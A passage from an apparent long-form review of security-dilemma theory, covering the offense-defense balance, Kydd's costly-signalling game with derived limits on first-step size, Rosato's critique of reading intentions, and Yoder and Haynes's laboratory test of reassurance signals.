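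Distinguishability is easiest to see with nuclear weapons, although the usual meanings of offense and defense are reversed. Under mutual deterrence, each side is safe because it could destroy the other's cites after being attacked. A system that protects cities is therefore offensive, since a state with nothing to fear from retaliation could attack or make threats. Glaser supports limits on missile defenses for this reason. Land-based missiles serve both purposes, because they can retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles before launch. In 1978, by contrast, Jervis thought submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and one side's submarine missiles could not destroy the other's. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. A state could even show that it did not want to attack by giving up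 the means of hunting missile submarines, though Jervis concedes that navies also need those means to protect their shipping.

The two questions together give four combinations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| Conditions | What a security seeker should do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier, and forces for attack and defense look the same | Arm heavily, react fast, and be ready to strike first | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
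| Defense is easier, but forces look the same | Keep moderate forces and respond slowly to a rival's buildup | Most periods in history |
| Attack is easier, but forces can be told apart | Buy defensive forces and watch for offensive ones; strike first only if attack has a very large advantage | A hypothetical world in which missile submarines are easy to find |
| Defense is easier, and forces can be told apart | Buy only defensive forces | Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

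When attack is easier than defense and offensive and defensive forces look the same, Jervis accepts much of what Mearsheimer says about all international politics. Security seekers have to behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and cooperation is extremely hard. But Jervis treats this as one set of conditions among several, and says that no case fits it completely. If he is right that defense has been easier in most periods, security seekers have usually been able to show some restraint safely. They would still have found it hard to judge a rival by the kinds of weapons it bought, because states that build forts usually also have armies that can advance beyond them.

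The years before 1914 appear twice in the table. Bismarck's short, easy victories had convinced European governments that attackers win quickly, and they planned accordingly. But when war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Even Germany, with powerful enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure by building strong defenses.

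Glaser lists several good reasons a security seeker may have to buy offensive forces even when defense is easier. It may have promised to protect distant allies, it may need to retake land lost at the start of a war, or it may want to deter a rival by threatening a counterattack. Between the world wars, France could help its allies in Eastern Europe only by invading Germany, and forces capable of invading Germany were a threat to it whatever France intended. So a state's commitments to its allies can create a security dilemma even where its geography would otherwise have prevented one.

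### The dispute over the offense-defense balance

This argument can guide policy only if someone can determine where the offense-defense balance lies. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. A higher ratio means a greater advantage for defense. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion to break through, the ratio is 3.

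The ratio is separate from power. With a ratio of 3, two states with equal budgets are both safe, but a state with four times its neighbor's budget can conquer that neighbor. Glaser and Kaufmann measure the ratio for a particular pair of states, since the same weapons may favor the attacker on a plain and the defender across a strait. They also assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can.

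Mearsheimer writes that he does not consider the offense-defense balance a useful concept, although it is central to Glaser's theory. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he argued against defensive realism that history offers little support for the claim that offense rarely succeeds. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments mostly start the wars they expect to win. Attackers could therefore win often even in a period when defense usually had the advantage, since the hopeless attacks would never take place. Strong states also beat weak ones at almost any offense-defense balance.

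A more troubling objection is that the balance may be impossible to judge before a war. The general staffs of 1914 had spent their careers on the subject and got it badly wrong. Jervis himself says that many cases are difficult to judge. Glaser and Kaufmann can reply that their ratio describes what well-used forces could achieve, so the generals' error does not show that no balance existed. This reply saves the concept but makes it less useful as advice, because Glaser wants to tell states what they should do, and a state can only act on its best estimate. If that estimate is poor, the state can attach only a rough probability to the balance, as it does to its rival's motives.

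Glaser also acknowledges a challenge from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that the frequency of war over broad historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions. If Fearon is right, the balance explains less about when wars happen than Jervis hoped, but it could still be relevant to what a particular state should do about a particular neighbour.

Mearsheimer's own theory depends on something very like the offense-defense balance. He says that oceans keep any state from conquering the world, and that nuclear arsenals able to survive a first strike make war between their owners especially unlikely. Both are claims about how hard it is to attack. He could say that these two facts are obvious and permanent, unlike fine judgements about tanks and artillery. That distinction is reasonable, but Glaser could still rely on the oceans and nuclear weapons, which are most of what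 he needs for his argument about the United States and China.

### When Glaser recommends competing

The conditions Glaser describes can favor restraint, competition or even war. Glaser (2004) applied this to arms races in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*. According to a summary of the article from the Austrian defense ministry (BMLV), one school of thought held that arms races reduce security, and another that they increase it by strengthening deterrence. Glaser thinks the effect depends on whether arming was the state's best option.

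Arming is rational when a state's situation requires a buildup, even if the buildup might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. A buildup that does not suit the situation is suboptimal, and the race that follows makes the state less safe. Only suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely. Evidence that arms races often precede wars therefore does not show that the states involved should have stopped, since some may have been arming because they were already in danger.

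The distinction matters because Glaser does not class every race as rational. He judges that three of the largest in recent history were mistakes that reduced the security of the state that made them: Germany's decision to build a fleet against Britain at the beginning of the twentieth century, Japan's naval competition with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to put several warheads on each missile from the 1970s.

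The American case shows how a weapon can change the balance. Jervis calculated that with one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed, so a first strike made little sense. A missile with several accurate warheads could threaten several of the rival's missiles. Jervis warned that if both sides relied on land-based missiles of this kind, they could recreate the most dangerous of his four worlds, in which each side is tempted to fire first.

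Glaser's judgement of these races relies on claims about what the alternatives would probably have led to. A defender of the German or American buildup could dispute those claims, but neither side could settle the dispute by pointing out that the states lived under anarchy.

The case for competing is strongest when a rival is probably greedy. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives the standard advice for dealing with such a rival, which is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages, making one's resolve clear, and trying to weaken it economically and politically. An insecure rival is a harder case because the same measures could make it more dangerous. A security seeker facing a greedy rival may also value territory that it would otherwise have left alone, because holding that territory would make it safer or weaken the rival. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser says that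 such a state's preferences shift from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma. He reports that some game theorists object that a player's payoffs should not depend on who the other player is, and he grants that a game with several rounds would represent the situation better.

A state also has more reason to compete if attack is easy, if its own defensive forces are bound to look threatening, or if it has the resources to win a race. Glaser finds that changes in power can add to the pressure to compete, because a state that expects to be weaker later may have to act while it can.

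Glaser's advice on China combines restraint and competition. In 2011 he thought the prospects for peace between the United States and China were quite good, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons give both a large defensive advantage. He saw Taiwan as the main danger. Integrating the island with the mainland is a top priority for China, and he wrote that it was an open question whether the United States could protect Taiwan and stay on good terms with China. According to New Books Network's summary of *Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025), he now wants the United States to end its security commitment to Taiwan. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the book says that he would give up some American commitments in Asia and strengthen others.

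## How restraint can reveal a state's motives

The calculations so far have treated a government's trust in its rival as fixed. Glaser and other defensive realists argue that the rival can change it, because a state's actions are evidence of its motives. If they are right, a security seeker facing a distrustful neighbour can start with a limited step that shows its motives, rather than having to choose between arming and risking everything on restraint.

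An act is evidence of a state's motives only if one kind of state is more likely to do it than the other. Promises fail this test because a greedy state would make them as readily as a security seeker. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be greedy as not, so its trust, t, is 0.5, and it proposes a limit on missiles. Eight in ten security seekers would accept the limit, but only two in ten greedy states would. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is a security seeker rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8. A costly signal is an act that a security seeker is willing to take and a greedy state is not. If no greedy state would ever take the act, seeing it once raises trust to 1.

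In 2013, the political scientists Acharya and Ramsay published a model that they took to support offensive realism. Yoder and Haynes object that states in that model can communicate only through cheap talk, meaning statements they can make without giving anything up. The model therefore can't show that states would also fail to reassure each other through their actions.

### Why restraint costs a greedy state more

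The game with four outcomes shows why restraint is worse for a greedy state than for a security seeker. Restraint lowers the payoff of either kind of state by 1 if the rival arms. If the rival is also restrained, it raises a security seeker's payoff by 1 and lowers a greedy state's by 1. Kydd's argument starts from this difference. Both kinds of state value their safety and lose equally if a rival takes advantage of them, but only the greedy state also gives up something it wanted to take.

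In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) lists four kinds of military restraint that realists have proposed as signals: cutting one's own forces, signing arms control agreements, passing up easy chances to expand, and buying defensive weapons even when offensive ones would be more efficient.

Arms cuts and treaties can also reveal a state's motives. A state that scraps half its armored divisions loses some protection and may no longer be able to overrun its neighbor, which is a further loss only if it was planning to invade. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement has to favor the other side to be convincing, since a greedy state would willingly sign one that left it relatively stronger.

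Passing up a chance to expand is evidence of a state's motives because a greedy state wants territory for its own sake. If a state leaves an almost undefended neighbouring province alone year after year, it probably does not want the province very much. However, a security seeker may want the province too, as Britain wanted the approaches to India. Yoder accepts that when territory adds to a state's power and the state has other enemies to worry about, leaving the territory alone makes even a security seeker somewhat less safe.

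A state can signal that it seeks security by spending its budget on fortifications. This leaves less money for forces that could advance, which a greedy state would regret more than a security seeker would. But the signal works only if its rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and Yoder notes that the leading weapons of a period often serve both purposes.

### The double bind

A signal has to put the sender at enough of a disadvantage that a greedy state would not send it, but security seekers bear some of that disadvantage too. Suppose a state has a thousand tanks and a neighbour it does not trust. Scrapping six hundred of them would be convincing but might invite an invasion. Scrapping twenty old ones would be safe, but a greedy state could do that too, and then wait for its neighbour to relax. Offensive realists argue that most real signals are either too risky to send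 when trust is low or too safe to be convincing. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem."

Evan Braden Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that reassurance is no easier under the conditions defensive realists consider most favorable, in which defense is easier than attack and states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. When defense has the advantage, every state has a reason to buy defensive forces, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and a state has to make large concessions to prove what its motives are. In his view, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if they can distinguish offensive from defensive forces and neither has the advantage.

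Yoder mostly agrees. When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and are more efficient, a security seeker loses nothing by buying only defensive weapons. But many greedy states would do the same, and only the greediest would reveal their motives by buying offensive ones. When offensive weapons are more efficient, choosing defensive ones reveals more about a state's motives but leaves it less safe.

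This weakens Glaser's argument less than it may seem. If defense is much easier than attack, being caught unprepared does less harm, so L is smaller and a security seeker needs less trust to show restraint. Two states behind strong defenses can coexist for a long time without learning much about each other's motives. Montgomery's argument is a stronger objection where attack is easier, because a security seeker there badly needs to know its rival's motives and takes a serious risk by revealing its own.

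Yoder also explains why reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A leader who publicly vows to defend a border town will look weak if he backs down. That prospect deters leaders who are bluffing, but not those who mean it, since they don't expect to back down. Promises of restraint seldom work this way, because voters, particularly hawkish ones, are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for breaking a promise to make them. Kydd has suggested that a government could bind itself by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder points out that this would also make it harder for the government to act against other enemies.

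Liberal scholars have suggested nonmilitary signals, such as supporting the international institutions that a rival values. Yoder thinks these are ambiguous as well, because a state that likes those institutions may still leave others to maintain them. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld open trade, and the British could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed the system or valued it but left Britain to maintain it.

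### Kydd's two-round model

Kydd answered the double bind with a model that he published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. Its central idea is that states can choose how much to risk. Two states play the four-outcome game twice. Each chooses restraint or arming, sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again. The first round can concern a smaller issue than the second, so its payoffs are the second round's payoffs multiplied by a number, α (alpha). If α is 0.2, the first issue matters a fifth as much.

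Yoder and Haynes, who built their laboratory test on this model, describe four equilibria. The states' initial trust and the size of the first step determine which one applies.

If trust is fairly high and the first step is small, both security seekers and greedy states show restraint in the first round. Security seekers learn nothing from this, but they trust each other enough to show restraint again in the second round, when greedy states exploit them. If trust is low and the first step is large, every state arms in both rounds, as offensive realists predict, because no security seeker will risk so much on a rival it distrusts.

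If trust is low and the first step is also small, security seekers show restraint in the first round and greedy states sometimes imitate them. Greedy states can't always do this, because restraint would then reveal nothing about a state's motives and distrustful security seekers would arm in the second round anyway. A state that sees its rival show restraint becomes somewhat more trusting, and in the second round it sometimes shows restraint and sometimes arms.

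The remaining outcome, which matters most to Kydd, is what game theorists call a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of state reveal themselves by behaving differently. In the first round, security seekers show restraint and greedy states arm. In the second, two security seekers know each other's motives and both show restraint. When trust is low, this requires a first step of intermediate size, large enough that a greedy state would rather take its gains at once than pretend to be a security seeker, but small enough that a security seeker will accept the risk. Kydd finds that such a step exists "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with."

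In a fifth equilibrium, everyone arms in both rounds, whatever the level of trust and the size of the first step. Kydd leaves it out for the same reason he sets aside mutual arming in the single game. Yoder and Haynes add that restraint in the first round helps two security seekers expect restraint from each other in the second. That is plausible, but the model still shows only that security seekers can reassure each other. They may fail if each expects the other to arm regardless.

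### How large the first step should be

The limits on α are derived here directly from the payoffs of the basic game, not from Kydd's proof. In that game, a state loses 1 if it is exploited and nothing if both states arm. The derivation assumes that both states expect security seekers to show restraint in the first round and greedy states to arm. It also assumes that a state seen arming in the first round will face an armed rival in the second.

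Start with what restraint costs in the first round. A greedy state gives up 1 if its rival shows restraint and loses 1 if its rival arms. Multiplied by the stakes, the cost is α in either case. A security seeker loses α if its rival is greedy, which has probability 1 − t, but gains α if its rival is another security seeker, which has probability t. Its expected cost is therefore

α(1 − t) − αt = α(1 − 2t).

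Restraint in the first round also brings a reward in the second, because a security-seeking rival will then show restraint in return. A security seeker gets 2 from this mutual restraint, and a greedy state gets 2 by arming and exploiting the rival. Either kind of state gets nothing if the rival is greedy, or if the state itself armed in the first round and lost the rival's trust. The expected reward for restraint is therefore 2t for both kinds of state.

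So both kinds can earn the same reward, but a security seeker pays less for it. A greedy state prefers to arm in the first round and reveal itself if its cost is at least as large as the reward:

α ≥ 2t.

A security seeker dares to show restraint if its cost is no larger than the reward, so α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. For t below one half, this gives

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If t is one half or more, restraint costs a security seeker nothing on average and there is no upper limit.

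| Trust (t) | Smallest first step that exposes a greedy state | Largest first step that a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 9.00 |

Yoder and Haynes give the model's predictions for eighteen combinations of trust and stakes, and all of them fit these limits. At t = 1/3, they predict separation when α is 0.8 or 1, but not when it is 0.6 or less. They predict that everyone arms at α = 2, which is exactly on the upper limit. A security seeker there is indifferent between restraint and arming, so either behavior fits the formula. At t = 1/2, separation begins at α = 1, exactly on the lower limit. At t = 2/3, the lower limit is 1.33, and they predict separation only at α = 2, the only value they used above that limit.

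Kydd is therefore right that a suitable first step always exists in this model. As long as t is above zero, 1 − 2t is less than 1, so a security seeker loses less from restraint than a greedy state does, and some value of α will separate them. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. At t = 1/3, the largest suitable step is three times the smallest, while at t = 0.1 the largest is only a quarter larger than the smallest.

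Distrustful states therefore have to judge the stakes much more accurately. A first step with α = 1.2 separates the two kinds of state whenever trust is between about 0.27 and 0.60, so a government can be quite wrong about the level of trust and still choose well. A step with α = 0.22 works only if trust is between about 0.09 and 0.11. Greedy states will sometimes imitate it if trust is 0.12, and security seekers won't take it at all if trust is 0.08. Choosing too small a step does less harm than choosing too large a one, because restraint is still some evidence of good motives even when a few greedy states imitate it.

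A large loss from being exploited has the same effect as low trust. If both kinds of state lose L rather than 1 when they are exploited, the same reasoning gives a lower limit on the size of the first step of 2t/(L(1 − t) + t) and an upper limit of 2t/(L(1 − t) − t), which applies when t is below L/(1 + L). When L is 9 and trust is 0.5, suitable steps run from 0.20 to 0.25, the same range as in the basic game with trust of 0.1. When L is 99 and trust is 0.5, the range is only 0.0200 to 0.0204. A government that could be ruined by one mistake would therefore need a first issue worth almost exactly a fiftieth of the main one, and real governments can hardly measure stakes that finely.

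The outlook is much better at moderate values. A government that is 85 percent sure its rival is a security seeker, with L at 9 and no penalty for mutual arming, should arm if it faces a single decision. If it can begin with another issue, any first step between about 0.77 and 3.4 times as important as the main issue would let two security seekers identify each other and then show restraint on the main issue. A suitable first step may well be almost as important as the main issue, so advice to start with something trivial can be wrong.

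Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states, because rational states could not ignore such signals and so could not keep assuming the worst. Their argument is persuasive against the claim that uncertainty alone forces every security seeker to compete, since some states in Kydd's model reassure each other despite being uncertain. But their conclusion is too strong for offensive realism as a whole, because offensive realists can accept the mathematics and argue that the conditions it requires are rare.

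### What the model assumes

The states in Kydd's model keep the same motives in both rounds, so a rival that proves peaceful over the first issue is still peaceful when the second comes up. The model therefore does not address Mearsheimer's worry that intentions change.

The game also assumes that each state sees what the other did in the first round. Inspection matters most when trust is low, because even a small chance of hidden arming can then keep trust below the level that justifies restraint. Suppose trust starts at 0.1 and one greedy state in ten can arm without its rival noticing. Even if every security seeker shows restraint and every greedy state arms, apparent restraint raises trust only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. That barely justifies restraint in the second round of the basic game, and it is far below the 0.9 needed when L is 9.

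The players also know each other's possible payoffs, including how much each kind of state values each issue. Kydd suggests that two states might begin with a trade treaty and move on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state can have compatible goals on trade and incompatible ones on security, so keeping the first treaty may be little evidence that it would keep the second. Hostile acts can be ambiguous for the same reason. China may want the disputed waters of the South China Sea for their resources, for military power in the region, for control over shipping, or because it regards them as part of the nation. The United States has much more to fear from some of these motives than from others, and China has an incentive to claim the less alarming ones whatever its real motives are.

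The payoffs also leave out changes in power. A greedy state that expects to be stronger later has an extra reason to behave well now, because showing greed early might lead others to block its rise. Suppose exploiting a rival in the second round would be worth 3 to it instead of 2. With trust at 0.1, it would imitate any first step smaller than 0.3, while a security seeker would still risk no more than 0.25, so there would be no step that only a security seeker would take. With trust at 1/3, steps between 1 and 2 would still work. A suitable step is therefore guaranteed to exist at every level of trust only if the reward for deception is no larger than the reward for honest cooperation.

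Yoder thinks this explains why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China was mostly cooperating with American-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have had good reason to do the same while its economy grew. Yoder and Haynes report that reassurance is still possible in theory in later models, which allow for shifting power. In his more recent article, Yoder does not deny this, but he treats power shifts as a serious obstacle that the original model left out.

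Finally, states need a first issue of the right size. Splitting a large deal into smaller ones, as Jervis suggests, often provides one, but some issues can't be divided, such as control of a fortress that guards a state's only mountain pass. If the first step has to be as large as the main issue, α is fixed at 1, and in the basic game the signal works only when trust is between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, security seekers trust each other enough to show restraint anyway. Below 0.25, two security seekers with no smaller issue to start with will both arm.

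## Whether leaders can rely on such signals

In Kydd's model, a first step of the right size makes security seekers and greedy states behave differently. But real governments have to interpret whatever their rivals do, and much of that behavior could come from either kind of state. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a great power's character nor its conduct reliably reveals its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm.

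### Rosato's case against reading intentions

Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He summarizes his reasons in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief based on the article. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie about them, so other governments have to guess from indirect evidence.

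He thinks arms policy provides few signals that leaders can rely on. Deep cuts would leave a great power vulnerable and make it look irresolute, so they are rare. A preference for defensive weapons would be hard to recognize, because governments have never managed to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, despite trying at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Great powers also need a mixture of weapons for their several missions, so they can't choose weapons to send a message.

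Membership of institutions doesn't persuade him either. He says that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against rule-breakers. This is too strong for the United Nations, whose Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against themselves, which supports his broader point that nobody can make powerful states obey the rules they establish.

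Rosato argues that shared ideology is no better a guide, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. The example depends on counting the Kaiser's Germany as liberal, which many historians would dispute. Rosato also says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Even if true, that doesn't show how democracies treat each other, which is what a democracy needs to know when judging another.

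He thinks past behavior is informative only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances, and circumstances keep changing. States also mislead each other, since an aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims and a peaceful state may act aggressively to scare off attackers.

One of his arguments would apply even if Kydd's signals worked perfectly. According to the International Security brief, a state's goals are a poor guide to its intentions, because a security seeker may plan to make itself safe by peaceful means or by eliminating its rivals. In the game, trust is the probability that the rival is a security seeker, but the government needs to know whether the rival will show restraint, and a frightened security seeker may not. This limits what signals of motive can achieve, though knowing the motive still helps, because a greedy state will arm even after its fears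 are gone.

Most of Rosato's other points show that each kind of evidence is weak, not that it is worthless. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be greedy as not. It then sees the rival do six things, each of which 60% of security seekers would do but only 40% of greedy states would. One of these acts raises trust from 0.5 to 0.6. All six raise it to about 0.92, which is enough for restraint when L, the loss from being exploited, is 9. This calculation assumes that the six acts are independent. If each kind of state tends to do all six or none, the government learns little more from six acts than from one, and a careful deceiver would try to do all six.

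The brief contrasts great powers that are confident of their peers' peaceful intentions with those that are uncertain. It leaves out the degrees of trust in between, which Glaser's case for restraint relies on. Glaser, Kydd and the political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen responded to Rosato's article in *Correspondence* (2015), an exchange in which Rosato also took part.

Like Mearsheimer, Rosato thinks the greatest difficulty is that intentions can change. He argues that a government can revise its plans because of new leaders or changes in technology, alliances or the distribution of power. He therefore calls an intense contest between the United States and China virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. He is right that no signal sent today can bind the government of 2045. But a state mainly needs a forecast for the few years it would take to rearm, and current leaders and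 policies are much better evidence of intentions over that period than over thirty years.

In a later book, Rosato examined cases in which great powers had supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He concluded that they mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. If he is right, full trust is rarer than optimists suppose, but states may not need full trust to limit their competition.

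### Signals from a rising power

Changes in power make Rosato's problem worse, because a greedy state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Yoder points out in his 2026 article that growing power has the opposite effect on threats. A rising state's vow to fight for an island is more believable because the state will be more willing to fight as its power grows.

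He also explains that a state has a reason to reassure a distrustful rival only if the rival could protect itself in ways that hurt the state, for instance by arming or by seizing valuable territory. If the rival can do nothing, the state gains more by looking determined and demanding concessions. Greedy states also want to avoid a harmful response, so they have a reason to fake peaceful signals.

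Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, proposes that a declining state use limited containment, short of war. In his model, this gives a rising state less incentive to send dishonest signals, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of its motives.

In the earlier example, no first step could separate the two kinds of state. Trust was 0.1, exploitation was worth 3 to a greedy state, and a security seeker would risk a step of at most 0.25. If containment lowers the value of exploitation to 2.4, a greedy state will imitate only steps smaller than 0.24, so a step between 0.24 and 0.25 reveals a security seeker. But if containment also lowers the value of mutual restraint from 2 to 1.9, a security seeker will risk slightly less than 0.24, and again no step separates the two. Containment therefore has to hurt a greedy state more than a security seeker. Refusing to sell a rival parts for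 landing craft might do that, while a general trade embargo probably would not.

This makes the two camps' policies harder to tell apart. A government might restrict a rival's military growth because it assumes the worst about the rival's intentions, as Mearsheimer would advise, or because it wants to find out what they are, and the rival may not be able to tell which. Schram and Yoder also argue, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, that limited conflict can prevent larger conflict and help potential adversaries build trust. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), costly messages can prevent unnecessary wars but can also prolong the stalemate once violence has begun.

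A signal is also harder to read if the receiving state doesn't know how patient the sender is. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, studied states that are unsure of both a rival's goals and its time horizon. He found that impatience can make signals more credible, because an impatient state is less willing to give something up now for a chance to deceive later.

In the basic two-round game with trust of 0.25, patient security seekers and patient greedy states act differently if the first step is between 0.5 and 1. If states count second-round payoffs at half their value, the range falls to between 0.25 and 0.5. A step of 0.4 exposes an impatient greedy state, but a patient one would take the step to pass as a security seeker. A step of 0.75 works for patient states but is too risky for an impatient security seeker. A government that sees its rival accept a modest treaty would therefore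 need to know how far ahead the rival is looking to judge how much it gave up. Haynes finds that under other conditions impatience leads states to hedge, which weakens their signals, but that uncertainty about both goals and time horizons can make cooperation possible in a wider range of conditions than uncertainty about goals alone.

### Doubt between states that both want security

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, describe a failure that can occur even if neither country suspects the other of greed. In their model, two countries are unsure about the offense-defense balance. If attack has the advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each should arm regardless of what the other does. If defense has the advantage, they are in a stag hunt. Each government receives an estimate of the balance, which can be extremely accurate.

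A security seeker with L at 9 and no penalty for mutual arming shows restraint only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other side will too. In this example, the offense-defense balance is above zero when defense has the advantage, and the two governments' estimates of it differ by at most one unit, with every difference up to that limit equally likely.

A government with an estimate below −1 knows that attack has the advantage, so it arms. A government with a slightly higher estimate has to worry that its rival's is below −1. To be 90 percent sure that its rival's estimate is not that low, it needs an estimate of at least −0.2 itself. But the rival reasons the same way and will arm if its estimate is below −0.2, so the government needs an estimate of at least 0.6. The rival can work that out too, which raises the requirement to 1.4, then to 2.2, and so on by 0.8 each time, so no estimate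 is high enough. Both governments therefore arm, even when both are certain that defense has the advantage and each is certain that the other knows it.

Few leaders would follow that chain of reasoning beyond its first few steps. Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears about how others see them. They think it fits the years before the First World War, when the powers misjudged the weapons of the day, better than the years before the Second, when Germany was dissatisfied with its position.

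The result also depends on the payoffs. In Acharya and Ramsay's examples with continuous estimates, the chain continues only if a state must be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. In the running example, that is true when L exceeds D, the cost of mutual competition, by more than 1. If L is 9 and D is 8.5, a state needs to be only one-third sure, and mutual restraint becomes possible. The chain also starts only if some possible estimates are so bad that arming is best whatever the rival does. If an ocean or a secure nuclear arsenal openly rules those out, the chain never starts. Glaser could therefore accept the model as a description of one dangerous set of conditions.

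Talking doesn't help the two governments much. A government that means to arm would still prefer an unarmed rival, so it will say whatever encourages the rival to show restraint. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails in several versions of their model, including one in which only one side speaks. In another, each side can send one of two messages, and talk fails if the loss from misplaced restraint is large enough. In the terms used here, L exceeding D by more than 7 is sufficient. They leave open whether richer conversations could work, and note that Baliga and Sjöström had found that talk could help in earlier models where states were unsure of each other's costs of arming.

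Yoder and Haynes object that the states in Acharya and Ramsay's model can only talk. They are right, but Acharya and Ramsay had largely conceded the point, writing that costly signals would probably be effective in many situations and that it would be a mistake to read their results as an unqualified endorsement of offensive realism. Unlike in Kydd's model, a costly signal here would have to show what a government believes about the weapons, since its wish for security is not in doubt. A state might do that by digging trenches along its border instead of building railways toward it.

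Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) later analyzed these problems together in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. They distinguish uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and doubt about its beliefs. A government may face all three, and a signal that resolves one can leave the others unresolved.

### Testing the signals on people

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people respond to costly signals as Kydd predicts. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each session, participants played Kydd's two-round game 24 to 43 times with randomly drawn partners.

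Each player learned whether they were benign (a security seeker) or hostile (a greedy state). They did not know their partner's type, only the chance that the partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type and rated their confidence in the guess from 50 to 100 percent. A correct guess earned 50 cents. The second round paid as follows.

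| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player arms alone | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both arm | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player shows restraint while the partner arms | $0 | $0 |

The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by α, the relative size of the first step, which was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Mutual restraint in that round earned a benign player 20 cents when α was 0.2 and $2 when α was 2.

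Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the test easy for Kydd's theory. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that benign players will begin with restraint. In 14 of them, it predicts that every benign pair will show restraint in the second round. They had first run trials only with trust of one-third, and they added the higher levels because players cooperated much less than predicted.

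The signals worked in the way Kydd describes. Benign players showed restraint in the first round about equally often at α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often at higher stakes. Hostile players were already much less willing to imitate them at 0.4 than at 0.2. As a result, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at α = 0.2 and nearly 85 percent at α = 2. The higher the stakes, the more players' trust rose after they saw a partner show restraint, and the more often benign players followed mutual restraint in the first round with restraint in the second.

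Benign pairs therefore did best at intermediate stakes, where restraint was both fairly common and fairly convincing. The same pattern held at the two higher levels of trust, although the model predicts complete success there at every value of α.

But the success rates were low. Across all trust levels combined, the rate of mutual restraint among benign pairs in the second round peaked at just over 40 percent, at α = 0.6. With trust of two-thirds, it peaked at 54 percent, at α = 1. With trust of one-third, benign pairs failed 60 to 80 percent of the time when α was between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts that they all succeed at 0.8 and 1.

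These figures make individual players look more distrustful than they were, because a pair succeeds only if both members show restraint. If the two choices were independent, a 54 percent success rate would mean that each player chose restraint nearly three-quarters of the time. The choices were probably not independent, since partners had watched each other in the first round, but it is still roughly true that modest distrust in each player is enough to make about half of the pairs fail.

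### Irrational, but perhaps true to life

Yoder and Haynes looked for signs that players were assuming the worst. They picked out the conditions in which a benign player should have begun with restraint, given how other players actually behaved. In those conditions, benign players armed 43.4 percent of the time. With trust of two-thirds and α at 0.6, arming had an expected payoff of 65 cents, compared with 91 cents for beginning with restraint.

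The players who armed in such conditions also learned less from what they saw. After a partner showed restraint, their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for players who had shown restraint themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the restrained players. Yoder and Haynes think many of them held irrationally pessimistic beliefs, though they allow that dislike of risk may have contributed. Some of the gap may also be due to inattention rather than fear, since careless players would guess badly and earn less than they could. However, the players' comments suggested that they largely understood the game, and their behavior did not change much during a session.

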